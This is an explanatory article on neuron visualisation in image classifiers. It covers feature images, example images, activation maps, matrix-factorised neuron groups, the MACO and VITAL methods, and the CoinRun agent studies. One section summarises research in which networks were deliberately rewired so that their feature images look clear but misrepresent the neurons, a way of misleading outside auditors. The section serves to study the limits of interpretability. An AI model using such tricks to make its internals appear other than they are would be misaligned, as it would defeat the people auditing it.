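# Can people make sense of neuron visualisations when the feature image is unclear?

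## What is shown to a person when a neuron is visualised?

Neuron visualisation uses pictures to find out what the parts of an image-recognising neural network respond to. The network learns its internal detectors, called neurons, from data, usually labelled photographs. Nobody decides in advance what each neuron should look for, so researchers study them afterwards. For one neuron, they may show a viewer a synthetic image that activates it strongly (the feature image), real images that also activate it (example images), and a map of where it responds in one image (the activation map). The feature image sometimes plainly contains floppy ears or fur, but it can also be a swirl of texture that means nothing to the viewer, even when the activation map highlights one part of a photograph.

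In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues describe an extreme case of unclear feature images. Their network played CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and spinning saw blades to collect a coin at the end of each level. When they synthesised images to excite its neurons, every layer they tried after the first produced "only featureless clouds of color". They adjusted the method in several ways and retrained the network on a more varied version of the game, but the images did not noticeably improve. However, the game frames that most excited combinations of neurons in one of those layers showed coins, saw blades, the corners of boxes and the ends of platforms. The researchers labelled all sixteen combinations they displayed, though one label ended in a question mark. A coloured overlay on a frame of play then picked out the coins, enemies and saws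 separately. The network had evidently learned to find these objects, even though the synthetic images did not reveal them.

### The numbers behind the pictures

All of these pictures come from the numbers that a layer of the network computes when it processes an image. One such network is GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, a classifier described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) and used in much of the work on feature images. It takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and sorts it into one of 1,000 classes. One of its middle layers, 4d, turns the photograph into a block of 14 × 14 × 528 numbers.

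The two 14s are height and width. They form a coarse grid over the photograph, with one cell for every 16 pixels in each direction, although the detectors take in larger, overlapping areas. The 528 is the number of detectors, or channels. The layer runs the same 528 detectors at each of the 196 positions, so one photograph produces 103,488 numbers in this layer. Each number is an activation. It has no unit, and a larger value means a stronger response. $a_{ijk}(x)$ denotes the activation of detector $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ when the network processes image $x$.

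A neuron here is one of the 528 detectors, taken across all its positions. Papers also call it a channel, a unit or a feature map, though some use "neuron" only for a detector at a single position. For a fixed $k$, the 14 × 14 grid is that neuron's activation map for that photograph. To display the map, software stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and colours it in. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), for instance, describes maps of 64 × 64 cells stretched smoothly over images of 128 × 128 pixels. The soft outline of a glowing patch comes partly from this stretching, so a viewer can't read much into exactly where the patch ends.

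A neuron group is a weighted combination of neurons in one layer. With a weight $w_k$ for each neuron, the group's response at a position is

$$g_{ij}(x)=\sum_k w_k\,a_{ijk}(x),$$

which is again a grid, so a group has an activation map just as a neuron does. Researchers usually obtain the weights by looking for neurons that tend to respond together. The reason for bothering is that networks rarely use neurons in isolation. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) compares neurons to the letters of the alphabet: letters are the basis of English, but one learns far more about what English can express from seeing how they combine into words. The combinations can be quite literal. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, added a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics, and the feature image of the sum was a black-and-white mosaic.

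Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, fit the same description with small changes. They cut the image into patches and keep a list of numbers for each patch. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, treat each position in that list as a channel and synthesise feature images for it much as they do for older networks.

### Real images and synthetic ones

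Example images are the easier kind to make. Researchers run a large collection of images through the network, rank them by how strongly the neuron responds, and keep the top few, commonly nine. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea to the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel, who in the 1950s showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular angle. They also list three problems with the method. If a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, a viewer can't tell from that photograph whether the neuron responded to the bird or the branch. The top nine images may all show one pattern even though the neuron responds to several. The collection may also lack an image that would make clear what the neuron responds to.

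A feature image avoids the collection altogether. Researchers start from random noise and change the pixels, step by step, so that the neuron responds more and more strongly. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the goal as

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;\bigl[L_v(x)-\lambda R(x)\bigr].$$

Here $x$ is any possible image, and $x^{*}$, the feature image, is the one that maximises the expression in brackets. $L_v(x)$ is the response of the target $v$ to the image. For a neuron, it is usually the average of $a_{ijk}(x)$ over all positions, so that the pattern may appear anywhere in the image. $R(x)$ is a non-negative penalty that grows as the image looks less natural. One common choice adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which penalises speckle. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the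 penalty counts against the response.

No one can check every possible image, so the search goes uphill in small steps. At each step $t$ the computer works out how a slight change to each pixel would alter the response and the penalty, and moves all the pixels accordingly:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon_1\frac{\partial L_v(x_t)}{\partial x_t}-\epsilon_2\frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The two $\epsilon$s are step sizes, and the second includes $\lambda$. The procedure resembles training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*. The same procedure can visualise a group of neurons if the group's response replaces the single neuron's. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) does this by adding up the responses of the neurons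 that contributed most to a prediction.

Without the penalty, the search tends to end in fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but doesn't look like anything recognisable. Nobody has a formula for "natural", so $R$ is always a stand-in for it, and a feature image reflects its maker's choices as well as the network. Fel and colleagues dropped the adjustable penalty. They fixed the overall mix of coarse and fine detail at the average for real photographs, and let the search change only how that detail is arranged.

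*Feature Visualization* argues for using optimised images alongside real ones mainly because optimisation separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely tends to accompany the cause. The top example images for a neuron that detects dog fur will be full of dogs, lawns and owners, but adding a lawn to an image optimised from noise would not increase the neuron's response. The article also shows that a single feature image can give a viewer a clear but slightly wrong idea of what a neuron detects. The feature image of one GoogLeNet neuron seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Further synthetic images, optimised to differ from one another, included some without eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur texture instead. The example images broadly agreed, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

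### "What" and "where"

Feature images and example images indicate what a neuron responds to in general, while an activation map shows where it responded in one image. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) illustrates the difference with a photograph of an iguana that raises GoogLeNet's scores for several classes at once. A heatmap for each class marks the regions that mattered, but not what the network detected in them. The feature image for each class is an example of what raises that score, but it is hard to match with anything on the iguana in the photograph.

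Maps laid over the example images help show what the neuron responds to. A single photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the neuron responds to the bird or the branch. If the maps cover the bird in each of nine photographs, the neuron is probably not responding to the branch, but it may still be unclear whether it responds to the feathers or the beak.

The CoinRun overlay was an attribution map, which is easy to mistake for an activation map because both usually appear as coloured patches on a picture. An activation map shows how strongly a neuron responded at each position. An attribution map estimates how much each position contributed to a later result, such as the score for "Labrador retriever" or, in CoinRun, the network's estimate of its chance of finishing the level. A neuron could respond strongly to a dog's collar without affecting the "Labrador retriever" score.

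Activation maps also come more directly from the network than feature images do. An activation map shows numbers that the network computed for that photograph, with only stretching and colouring added. A feature image is the result of a search. The search can fail even when the neuron is doing something simple, but a failure does not affect the activation map.

### The combined display

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues brought the pictures together in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill. They started with a "semantic dictionary", which lists the detectors for a given position in a photograph by strength of response. It replaces each detector's index number with its feature image, so the viewer reads "floppy ear" or "dog snout" from a row of icons instead of "detector 412".

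In one interactive display, the viewer compares two possible labels for a photograph by looking at the neurons in layer 4d that favour each label, with each neuron's feature image as its icon. Moving the pointer over an icon lays that neuron's activation map over the photograph. In a related display, this also shows the classes that the neuron supports, and clicking leads to the neurons in earlier layers that fed into it. Because hundreds of neurons are too many to look at, another version shows a handful of neuron groups. The example code in Lucid, the software library behind the article, makes six groups for a picture of a dog and a cat, each with its own icon, colour and map. It recalculates the groups for every photograph, so what a viewer learns about an icon on one photograph does not apply to the next.

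Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used pictures instead of words as labels because words can lose detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and how long the ears are and in what surrounds them, and a single phrase for all of them would hide these differences. A network might also learn patterns for which people have no word. This is a fair argument for pictures, but viewers may also be unable to recognise a pattern with no name in an icon.

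"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" closes by questioning whether a neuron keeps roughly the same meaning from one image to the next, and whether "that meaning [is] accurately reified by feature visualization". Every display that uses icons depends on the answer. Earlier work offers some support, since many GoogLeNet neurons seemed to match recognisable ideas. But the researchers had also found neurons that respond to a mixture, such as cats and cars, and they had picked GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. They called their interfaces speculative and reported no experiment with users.

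Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, still combined a feature image with examples, giving participants nine example images and a heatmap for each. The main change is that the pictures illustrate features recovered by a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to represent a layer's activity using a few active features from a large set.

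### Feeling, predicting and using

Someone who has studied such a display may feel that they understand the neuron, may be able to predict how it will respond to an image they have not seen, or may do some job better, such as working out why a network mislabelled a photograph. These are separate outcomes, and in practice a person can achieve one without the others.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested prediction with a forced choice: after seeing feature images for a neuron, a participant had to pick which of two photographs excited it more. People were right 82% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Their opinions of how interpretable the feature images were, however, were mixed. So some people could use pictures that they did not find especially intuitive. (The experiment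 had ten participants, and the photographs came from the extremes of each neuron's range, which favours high scores.)

The mismatch can also go the other way, with higher confidence alongside worse performance. Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features from six networks and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence was highest, at 3.68, for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, but descriptions of its features agreed with one another least. People who had to click where a feature would appear in a new image also did worst on DINOv2, scoring 71, where chance is 50. It would be wrong to say that people were badly misled about DINOv2, because confidence varied little across the six networks, from 3.38 to 3.68, while clicking scores ranged from 71 to 86.

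Research on explanations of AI systems in general has reached similar conclusions. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative work in which people's sense that a system was explainable was closely associated with their trust in it, but only modestly with their task accuracy. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a study of people with no expertise in machine learning or the subject matter, concludes that researchers should not rely on users' ratings without also using objective measures.

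Usefulness is the hardest of these to establish, as work on the game CoinRun shows. Hilton and colleagues used their labelled groups to decide what to delete from the network. When they removed the group they had labelled as saw blades, the share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies moving left stayed at 0.16%. They had no legible feature images for that layer and worked from game frames and overlays. Nobody tried the same edit without these pictures, so we don't know how much they helped. When the saws were invisible, the original network lost 32.20% of levels to them, far more than the 12.76% the edited network lost when they were visible. This implies that the network had other ways of detecting saws that the display had not revealed.

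## Why are some feature images unclear?

A feature image can be unclear because the optimisation that produced it went wrong, or because the neuron responds to something that one picture can't convey, such as two unrelated things. Better optimisation helps with the first problem, but it doesn't change what the neuron responds to.

### Noise, and the cost of removing it

*Feature Visualization* compares the fine-grained noise from an unpenalised search to an optical illusion for the network, because the patterns excite the neuron strongly although nothing like them occurs in real photographs. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) also got pictures that resembled noise when they optimised pixels directly for GoogLeNet. Such patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to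 make a network misclassify them. Zhu and Cangelosi use the same kind of optimisation to produce both feature images and adversarial examples.

Some feature images are unclear partly because of how networks shrink an image as they process it. Some layers skip positions, and others merge neighbouring positions into one. When the computer works backwards to find which pixels would raise the neuron's response, these layers create a checkerboard pattern, with some pixels counting for much more than their neighbours. The search then adds that pattern to the image at each step. *Feature Visualization* treats this as an important part of the explanation, but not all of it.

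Every remedy affects what the viewer sees. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels removes noise, but it also discourages real edges. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step favours patterns that survive such changes. Researchers can also restrict the search to images that a separate generator, trained on photographs, can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but a viewer can't tell which parts reflect the neuron and which come from the generator.

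Even the background of a feature image can be an artefact. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* uses a penalty on pixel values to promote dark backgrounds, so the darkness around a pattern in those images is not evidence about the feature. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues more generally that hand-designed penalties may introduce outside bias, and proposes EnergyDPS as a replacement.

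### Several patterns in one picture

Some feature images are unclear because the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated patterns. One neuron in GoogLeNet's layer 4e responds to the faces of cats and foxes, and also to car bodies. The search for a feature image looks for whatever excites the neuron most, without separating fur from bodywork. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual result as an unintelligible mix of colours, scales and parts of objects. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports similar neurons in ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier. One responded to burritos and dogs' bodies, another to mattresses and racing cars.

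A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. A layer with 528 neurons may need to represent thousands of features. Most of these features are absent from any given photograph, so they can share neurons without much confusion. Each neuron then helps represent several features, and its feature image shows a bit of each. If this is right, single neurons are the wrong thing to visualise, and researchers may do better to look for groups of neurons that separate the features.

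A group can also respond to more than one thing. Rathore and colleagues grouped similar activity in layer 4d and made a picture of each group's average. One group covered foxes, Siamese cats and hogs, and its picture was a blend of colours and textures that they could not clearly match to any part of an animal. In the CoinRun network, a neuron group that responded to coins also responded to a white square in the top left corner of the screen, which indicates that the character is running right at full speed. Hilton and colleagues discovered this only by collecting separate example images for each position. The network could use the same group for both because coins never appear in the left half of the screen.

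### Features with no everyday name

The early layers of GoogLeNet contain features that are real and simple but hard to put into words. Dey and colleagues looked for the image properties that best account for differences in the first layer's activity, and made a series of pictures for each. In one series, vertical stripes become more closely spaced. In another, the dark and light sides of edges swap, which is a change in phase. Other series show contrasts between particular colours, such as green and purple.

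The researchers had good reason to think these features were real. They first built an artificial layer of 28 filters that differed in stripe spacing, angle and phase, and one of the four statistical techniques they compared recovered all three properties. They could also check their results against an earlier catalogue of GoogLeNet's early neurons. A newcomer without that test or the catalogue might see only stripes.

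Neurons in later layers are harder to interpret because they are more numerous and complex, and because Dey and colleagues had no clear expectations to test. They also warn that people are more likely to notice a change they already expect, so a confident label may reflect confirmation bias. Readers cannot tell from a strange picture alone whether the neuron detects one unnamed pattern or a mixture of several.

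### Neurons that respond to absence

Some neurons respond more strongly when a pattern is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a pattern if adding that pattern to an image lowers the neuron's response. A network can achieve this with one positive connection and one negative connection:

$$z = p - s.$$

Here $z$ is the neuron's response before the network sets negative values to zero, $p$ is the strength of a pattern that excites it, and $s$ is the strength of a pattern that suppresses it. The response is highest when $p$ is large and $s$ is zero. A picture of maximum response may therefore look clear, but it shows only the exciting pattern and leaves out the suppressing one.

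Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to a detector of red and blue and a negative connection to a detector of green. The image patches that most activated this output showed only pixels of colours other than green, so a viewer would conclude that it detected red and blue.

They then tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each neuron in the last layer before the classification step, they took the 100 images that excited it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In VGG19, an older classifier, the average response was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a patch selected for exciting that neuron least. For ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was smaller in a vision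 transformer. In one of three illustrated examples, features of Leonbergers, a breed of dog, suppressed a neuron important for recognising Border Collies. This suppression would help the classifier tell similar breeds apart.

The remedy is to make a second picture that minimises the neuron's response instead of maximising it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made such pictures in 2017, but to show the range of a neuron's responses. Hesse and colleagues argue that these pictures are necessary because no improvement to the maximising picture would reveal what suppresses the neuron.

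### Old methods on deeper networks

The method in *Feature Visualization* controls noise by boosting coarse detail and applying about a dozen small transformations to the image. It works well on GoogLeNet and VGG, but Fel and colleagues found that it fails on newer networks however many transformations they add. They averaged the feature images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and found far more fine detail than in ordinary photographs. They had not seen this excess with older networks. They suspect boosting coarse detail stops working when a network is very deep.

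At least some of the difficulty people have in classifying feature images comes from the images themselves, since a neural network can misclassify them too. Görgün and colleagues made feature images for ResNet-50's classes and then ran ResNet-50 on them. It assigned only 21% of the images made with the 2017 method to the intended class, even though the method had optimised each image for that class.

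### Narrow training data

Feature images failed beyond the first layer of a network trained to play CoinRun, a game with only a few visual patterns. Hilton and colleagues suggest that the network could play well by picking out small arrangements of pixels. These shortcuts work on game frames, but the search for a feature image covers all possible images, where the shortcuts behave unpredictably.

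The diversity hypothesis may help explain why some feature images are unclear. According to the hypothesis, people can interpret a network's features at a given level of abstraction, such as edges or whole objects, only if the training data vary enough at that level, and enough variety usually produces such features. The video game CoinRun generates a new layout of objects for each game level, and researchers found understandable features mainly in the layer that detects objects. With little variety, a network can succeed by memorising, so training does not push it towards detectors that work in new situations. Variety alone does not guarantee understandable features, since they must also be useful for the task.

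To test the idea, Hilton and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged whether the features made sense. On average, they judged 20% of features interpretable in the networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000. The networks' success rate on new levels rose from about 63% to 99%. But the judgements were noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

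It also does not fully explain the clouds of colour. The judges worked from real game frames and attribution maps, and feature images remained useless even for the network with the most understandable features. Hilton and colleagues suggest that retraining on a more varied version of the game did not help because the network could still solve CoinRun with shortcuts, so the task did not force it to handle the extra visual variety.

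### How MACO and VITAL make clearer images

Fel and colleagues' way of fixing the mix of coarse and fine detail is called MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimisation. It relies on the fact that any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. People recognise objects mainly from phase, because phase determines where edges line up. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes and searches only over the phases:

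$$x^{*}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r\,e^{i\varphi^{*}}\right).$$

Here, $r$ stands for the magnitudes, averaged once over a large set of real photographs, and $\varphi^{*}$ stands for the phases that excite the neuron most. $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves together into an image. At each of 256 steps, the computer builds the image from the current phases, takes a random crop, adds a little noise, runs the result through the network and adjusts the phases to raise the neuron's response. It also records which pixels had the most influence and makes the rest of the final image transparent.

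Other classifiers recognised MACO's images more often than those from the 2017 method. For one vision transformer, a separate network called EfficientNet assigned 88% of MACO's images to the intended class, compared with 25% for the older method. MACO's images also helped people in a prediction experiment, while the older ones made no detectable difference. However, the more realistic images activated the target less strongly. When Fel and colleagues removed the transparency, cropping and noise, the images moved further from real photographs of the class, and the class's score rose from 5.12 to 11.7.

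VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, is designed to make an image that produces activity inside the network similar to that of real images, rather than one that maximises the response. For a class, it starts with 50 photographs of that class. For a neuron in a middle layer, it starts with the 50 image patches that excite the neuron most, each from a different photograph. VITAL runs these through the network and records the activations of every neuron in several layers.

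It then compares activations by rank. Suppose that a neuron's activations at four positions in the new image are 5, 1, 3 and 0, and that the reference images typically give 4, 2, 1 and 0 in descending order. The highest value, 5, gets a target of 4, the next highest, 3, gets a target of 2, and the other two already match. VITAL changes the pixels to reduce the average squared gap,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z_i-z_i^{r}\right)^2,$$

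where $z_i$ is the new image's activation at position $i$, $z_i^{r}$ is the reference value of the same rank, and $n$ is the number of positions. This discourages the repeated eyes and snouts that fill many feature images. An image covered in dog faces would have high activations nearly everywhere, which real photographs of dogs do not.

For neurons in middle layers, VITAL also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the target neuron's response. This is because patches that excite an ear detector may also contain grass, which simple matching would reproduce. VITAL also applies small penalties for speckle and extreme pixel values, and uses a transparency mask like MACO's. It takes about 40 seconds to generate an image of a class, and two to three minutes to generate one for a middle-layer neuron.

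VITAL's feature images depend more on the example images than earlier feature images did. Görgün and colleagues tested this by adding 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set. CLIP, a separate network that matches pictures with text, could then identify only 47% of the feature images, down from 67%. ResNet-50, the network under study, still put 99.9% of them in the intended class, so its classifications gave almost no sign that the references were contaminated.

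### What people made of VITAL's images

Görgün and colleagues recruited 58 volunteers for a study with three tasks. In the first, people saw the name of a class and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image fitted it. In the second, they saw image patches that strongly excited a middle-layer neuron and rated how well the neuron's feature images matched the patches. In the third, they saw a feature image for a class without its name and described the image in a word or short phrase. Software then scored how close each description was in meaning to the class name.

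VITAL did best on all three tasks. In the two rating tasks, it received about ten times as many high scores (4 or 5) as the other methods. In the description task, its median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher than theirs. Even at the 5th percentile, its images scored close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

The description task is the most convincing, because people had no hint of the answer. However, it used only classes, for which the right answer is known, and not the middle-layer neurons that researchers most need help with. In the task that covered middle-layer neurons, people judged how closely the pictures resembled patches that strongly excite the neuron, which is close to what VITAL optimises for. The study therefore shows that people can recognise VITAL's pictures more easily, but it is weaker evidence that they can work out what an unfamiliar neuron does.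 In a smaller prediction study of middle-layer neurons, with 42 people, answers were 95% correct with VITAL and 89% correct with MACO.

VITAL still fails on some images. People struggled with complex scenes, such as those for "vacuum cleaner" and "ambulance". The pictures of a Persian cat and a husky had unrealistic structure, which Görgün and colleagues attribute to the matching step losing local detail. Ranking activations discards their positions, so an image can contain the right amount of eye and fur in the wrong arrangement. For one vision transformer, "scorpion" and "water snake" were not clearly visible. Participants in the smaller study also had low confidence in some images of middle-layer neurons.

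### Clear images that mislead

When a feature image is unclear, viewers can at least tell that something is missing. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite problem in *Don't trust your eyes*, altering networks so that their feature images were clear but wrong.

They began with a GoogLeNet neuron that responds to feathers, $F$, and one that responds to doughnuts, $D$. They added a small classifier, $E$, which outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image from the optimisation process. The job is easy, since the search starts from noise and never produces anything much like a photograph. They then wired these together into a new neuron, $A$, which behaves roughly as follows:

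$$A=\max(0,\,D-kE)+\max\bigl(0,\,F-k(1-E)\bigr).$$

The constant $k$ is very large. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the doughnut term drops to zero and $A$ responds to feathers. During optimisation, $E$ is 0, so the feather term drops to zero and the search produces an image of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for every neuron in the last layer, and could make the feature images show anything they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

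A second trick needed no classifier. Feature images usually excite neurons far more than any photograph does, so the researchers added components to ResNet-50 that activate only when the response exceeds the natural range. All 512 neurons in one layer then had nearly identical feature images, and the network's accuracy did not change. Both tricks require access to the network's internals. They matter most if, say, a company supplies a network to an outside auditor who relies on feature images. They don't show that ordinary training produces such misleading feature images.

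For that reason Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered GoogLeNet. If a feature image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons in each layer as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 that between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the feature images scored close to 0, meaning that a feature image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas as to photographs of cats. Similarity rose only in the last third.

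Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature images do not explain how networks process natural images. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one network, one method from 2017 and the neurons of the last layer, which they chose because each has a known class. They acknowledge that some difference in early layers is harmless, because a feature image need not share a photograph's colours and textures. The mismatch in the middle layers is harder to dismiss, since those layers supposedly detect parts of objects. VITAL would probably do better on this test, but a good score would be weaker evidence because VITAL optimises for similar activity in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues also say that passing the test does not make a method trustworthy.

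They also proved a mathematical limit. Suppose that a viewer receives the images that produce a neuron's highest and lowest responses, along with the values of those responses, and uses some rule $D$ to predict its response to every other image. (This $D$ has nothing to do with the doughnut neuron.) For any neuron $f$, there is another possible neuron $f'$ with the same two images and values for which

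$$\left\|f'-D(\Phi(f'))\right\|_{\infty}\;\ge\;\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

$\Phi(f')$ is the information the viewer receives, and the left side is the largest error over all possible images. The right side is half the neuron's range, which is the largest error possible if the viewer always guesses the midpoint. No rule can guarantee a smaller error. The result holds for neural networks in general, including trained ones, and a companion theorem shows that the viewer can't even be sure whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is because knowing which image produces a neuron's strongest response doesn't determine how the neuron responds to other images.

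The theorem rules out a guarantee, but feature images may still be useful in practice. It concerns the worst case over all possible images, most of which look like static, and it allows any neuron that fits the two pictures, however unlikely training would be to produce it. It is therefore compatible with Borowski and colleagues' finding that participants could predict responses to photographs. The theorem also assumes that the viewer has no other evidence. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature images to come up with ideas about a neuron but not to confirm them, and always combining feature images with other evidence, such as example images. They note that people can manipulate example images too.

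Clarity and accuracy are therefore separate properties of a feature image. The doughnut is clear but doesn't match how the neuron responds to photographs. Noise from an unpenalised search does excite the neuron, even though people can't read it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may need to look less natural to reveal an accidental pattern that the network relies on. Görgün and colleagues encountered a similar trade-off with "agaric", a type of mushroom. VITAL's ordinary image shows an easily recognised whole mushroom. When they weighted the activations by their contribution to the classification, the stem disappeared and left mainly the cap, the part ResNet-50 appears to use.

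## What does an activation map tell you when the feature image is unclear?

An activation map can be informative even when the feature image is an unreadable blur, but it doesn't show why the response occurred where it did. Some of the most direct checks of what maps mean have been done on agents, which are networks that choose actions, usually in a game. Researchers can move an object in the game to see whether the map changes, then alter the numbers in the map to see whether the agent behaves differently.

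### How matrix factorisation makes groups

Many published maps belong to groups of neurons, and a common way to find groups is non-negative matrix factorisation. The method starts by laying out a layer's activations as a table $A$, with a row for each position and a column for each neuron. For GoogLeNet's layer 4d, the table has 196 rows and 528 columns. The computer then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to the original:

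$$A\approx ZD^{\top}.$$

Each column of $D$ lists how much of each neuron a group contains. The matching column of $Z$ is the group's map, which gives the amount of that group at each position. The computer adjusts $D$ and $Z$ to minimise the total squared difference between $A$ and $ZD^{\top}$, while keeping every entry at zero or above. With six groups, the two tables for layer 4d together hold 4,344 numbers, compared with 103,488 in $A$.

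Suppose that a photograph has only four positions and the layer has only three neurons. A dog's ear fills position 1 and extends slightly into position 2. Position 3 shows a car wheel, and position 4 shows bare road. The ear group has the recipe (1, 2, 0) and the map (3, 1, 0, 0), while the wheel group has the recipe (0, 1, 2) and the map (0, 0, 2, 0). Multiplying maps by recipes gives the activity of the layer:

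$$\begin{pmatrix}3&6&0\\1&2&0\\0&2&4\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\\0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row, for instance, is three helpings of the ear recipe: 3 × (1, 2, 0) = (3, 6, 0).

The second neuron belongs to both groups. Its own map is the middle column of $A$, (6, 2, 2, 0), which covers the ear and the wheel. It has the same value at position 2, the edge of the ear, as at position 3, the wheel, so nobody could separate them by looking at this neuron alone. The two group maps do separate them. (The names "ear" and "wheel" are only for convenience. Factorisation produces numbers, and a person has to look at photographs to name the groups.)

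A group's map also depends on the other groups in the set. Adding up the activations using the ear recipe as weights would give position 3 a score of 4, nearly as high as the 5 at position 2. Factorisation instead gives position 3 a zero on the ear map because the wheel recipe accounts for all the activity there.

Without the ban on negative numbers, the recipes (1, 3, 2) and (1, 1, −2) would fit the same table exactly, with the maps (1.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, −1, 0), and both maps would mix the ear with the wheel. When every number has to be zero or more, groups can add to one another but can't cancel out, and the ear and wheel groups are the only exact solution with two groups. Their scale is still arbitrary, because doubling a recipe and halving its map leaves the product unchanged, so a viewer can't compare the brightness of one group's map with another's. *The Building Blocks of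 Interpretability* reports that non-negative groups reproduce the activations less efficiently than groups without this restriction, but seemed more independent and meaningful, which was the researchers' impression rather than a measurement.

In a real layer the fit is only approximate, and any activity that the recipes don't capture is missing from every map. Researchers choose the number of groups. They also choose whether to factorise the activations, to summarise what the network detected, or the attributions, to summarise what affected its output.

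The displays in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* need new groups for each photograph. *Understanding RL Vision* avoids this by combining activations from a few thousand frames of the game CoinRun into one table before factorising it, so each group has the same channel weights in every frame. To map a new image, researchers can keep those weights fixed and fit only the map.

A fixed recipe may still pick out different things in different images. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) found that the leading group from FACE, an earlier factorisation method, highlighted a different region in each of several photographs of electric guitars. They propose choosing the names first. A language model suggests parts such as "maple neck", CLIP estimates where each part appears, and the computer fits only the recipes. Their "maple neck" group highlighted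 the neck in every photograph they show.

### Why a bad feature image does not spoil the map

An unreadable feature image is not evidence that a group's activation map is wrong, just as it isn't for a single neuron. The two pictures come from different halves of the factorisation. The map is a column of $Z$, which the computer calculates from the network's response to the photograph. The feature image comes from a separate search that starts from a column of $D$, and that search can fail without affecting the map.

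The map can also fail when the feature image is clear. If the computer could use only one group in the ear-and-wheel example, that group's map would have to cover both objects. Other problems affect both kinds of picture. If a neuron responds to ears and wheels, its feature image may blend the two, and its map will highlight both. Even then, maps on several photographs can be easier to interpret than the feature image, because a viewer may see the neuron respond to an ear in one and a wheel in another.

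The CoinRun network is the clearest example of activation maps being useful without readable feature images. Hilton and colleagues also tried to synthesise images for combinations of neurons, but these were no easier to read than the images for single neurons. They could still use the activation maps, shown as coloured overlays, to investigate the network's mistakes.

At one point, the network's estimate of its chance of finishing the level rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. In the overlay, the jump came from a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall. The network had misidentified the shape as a coin. At another point, the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. The overlay for the saw group was strongest on the game's character, who was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. A real saw was also on the screen but had less effect.

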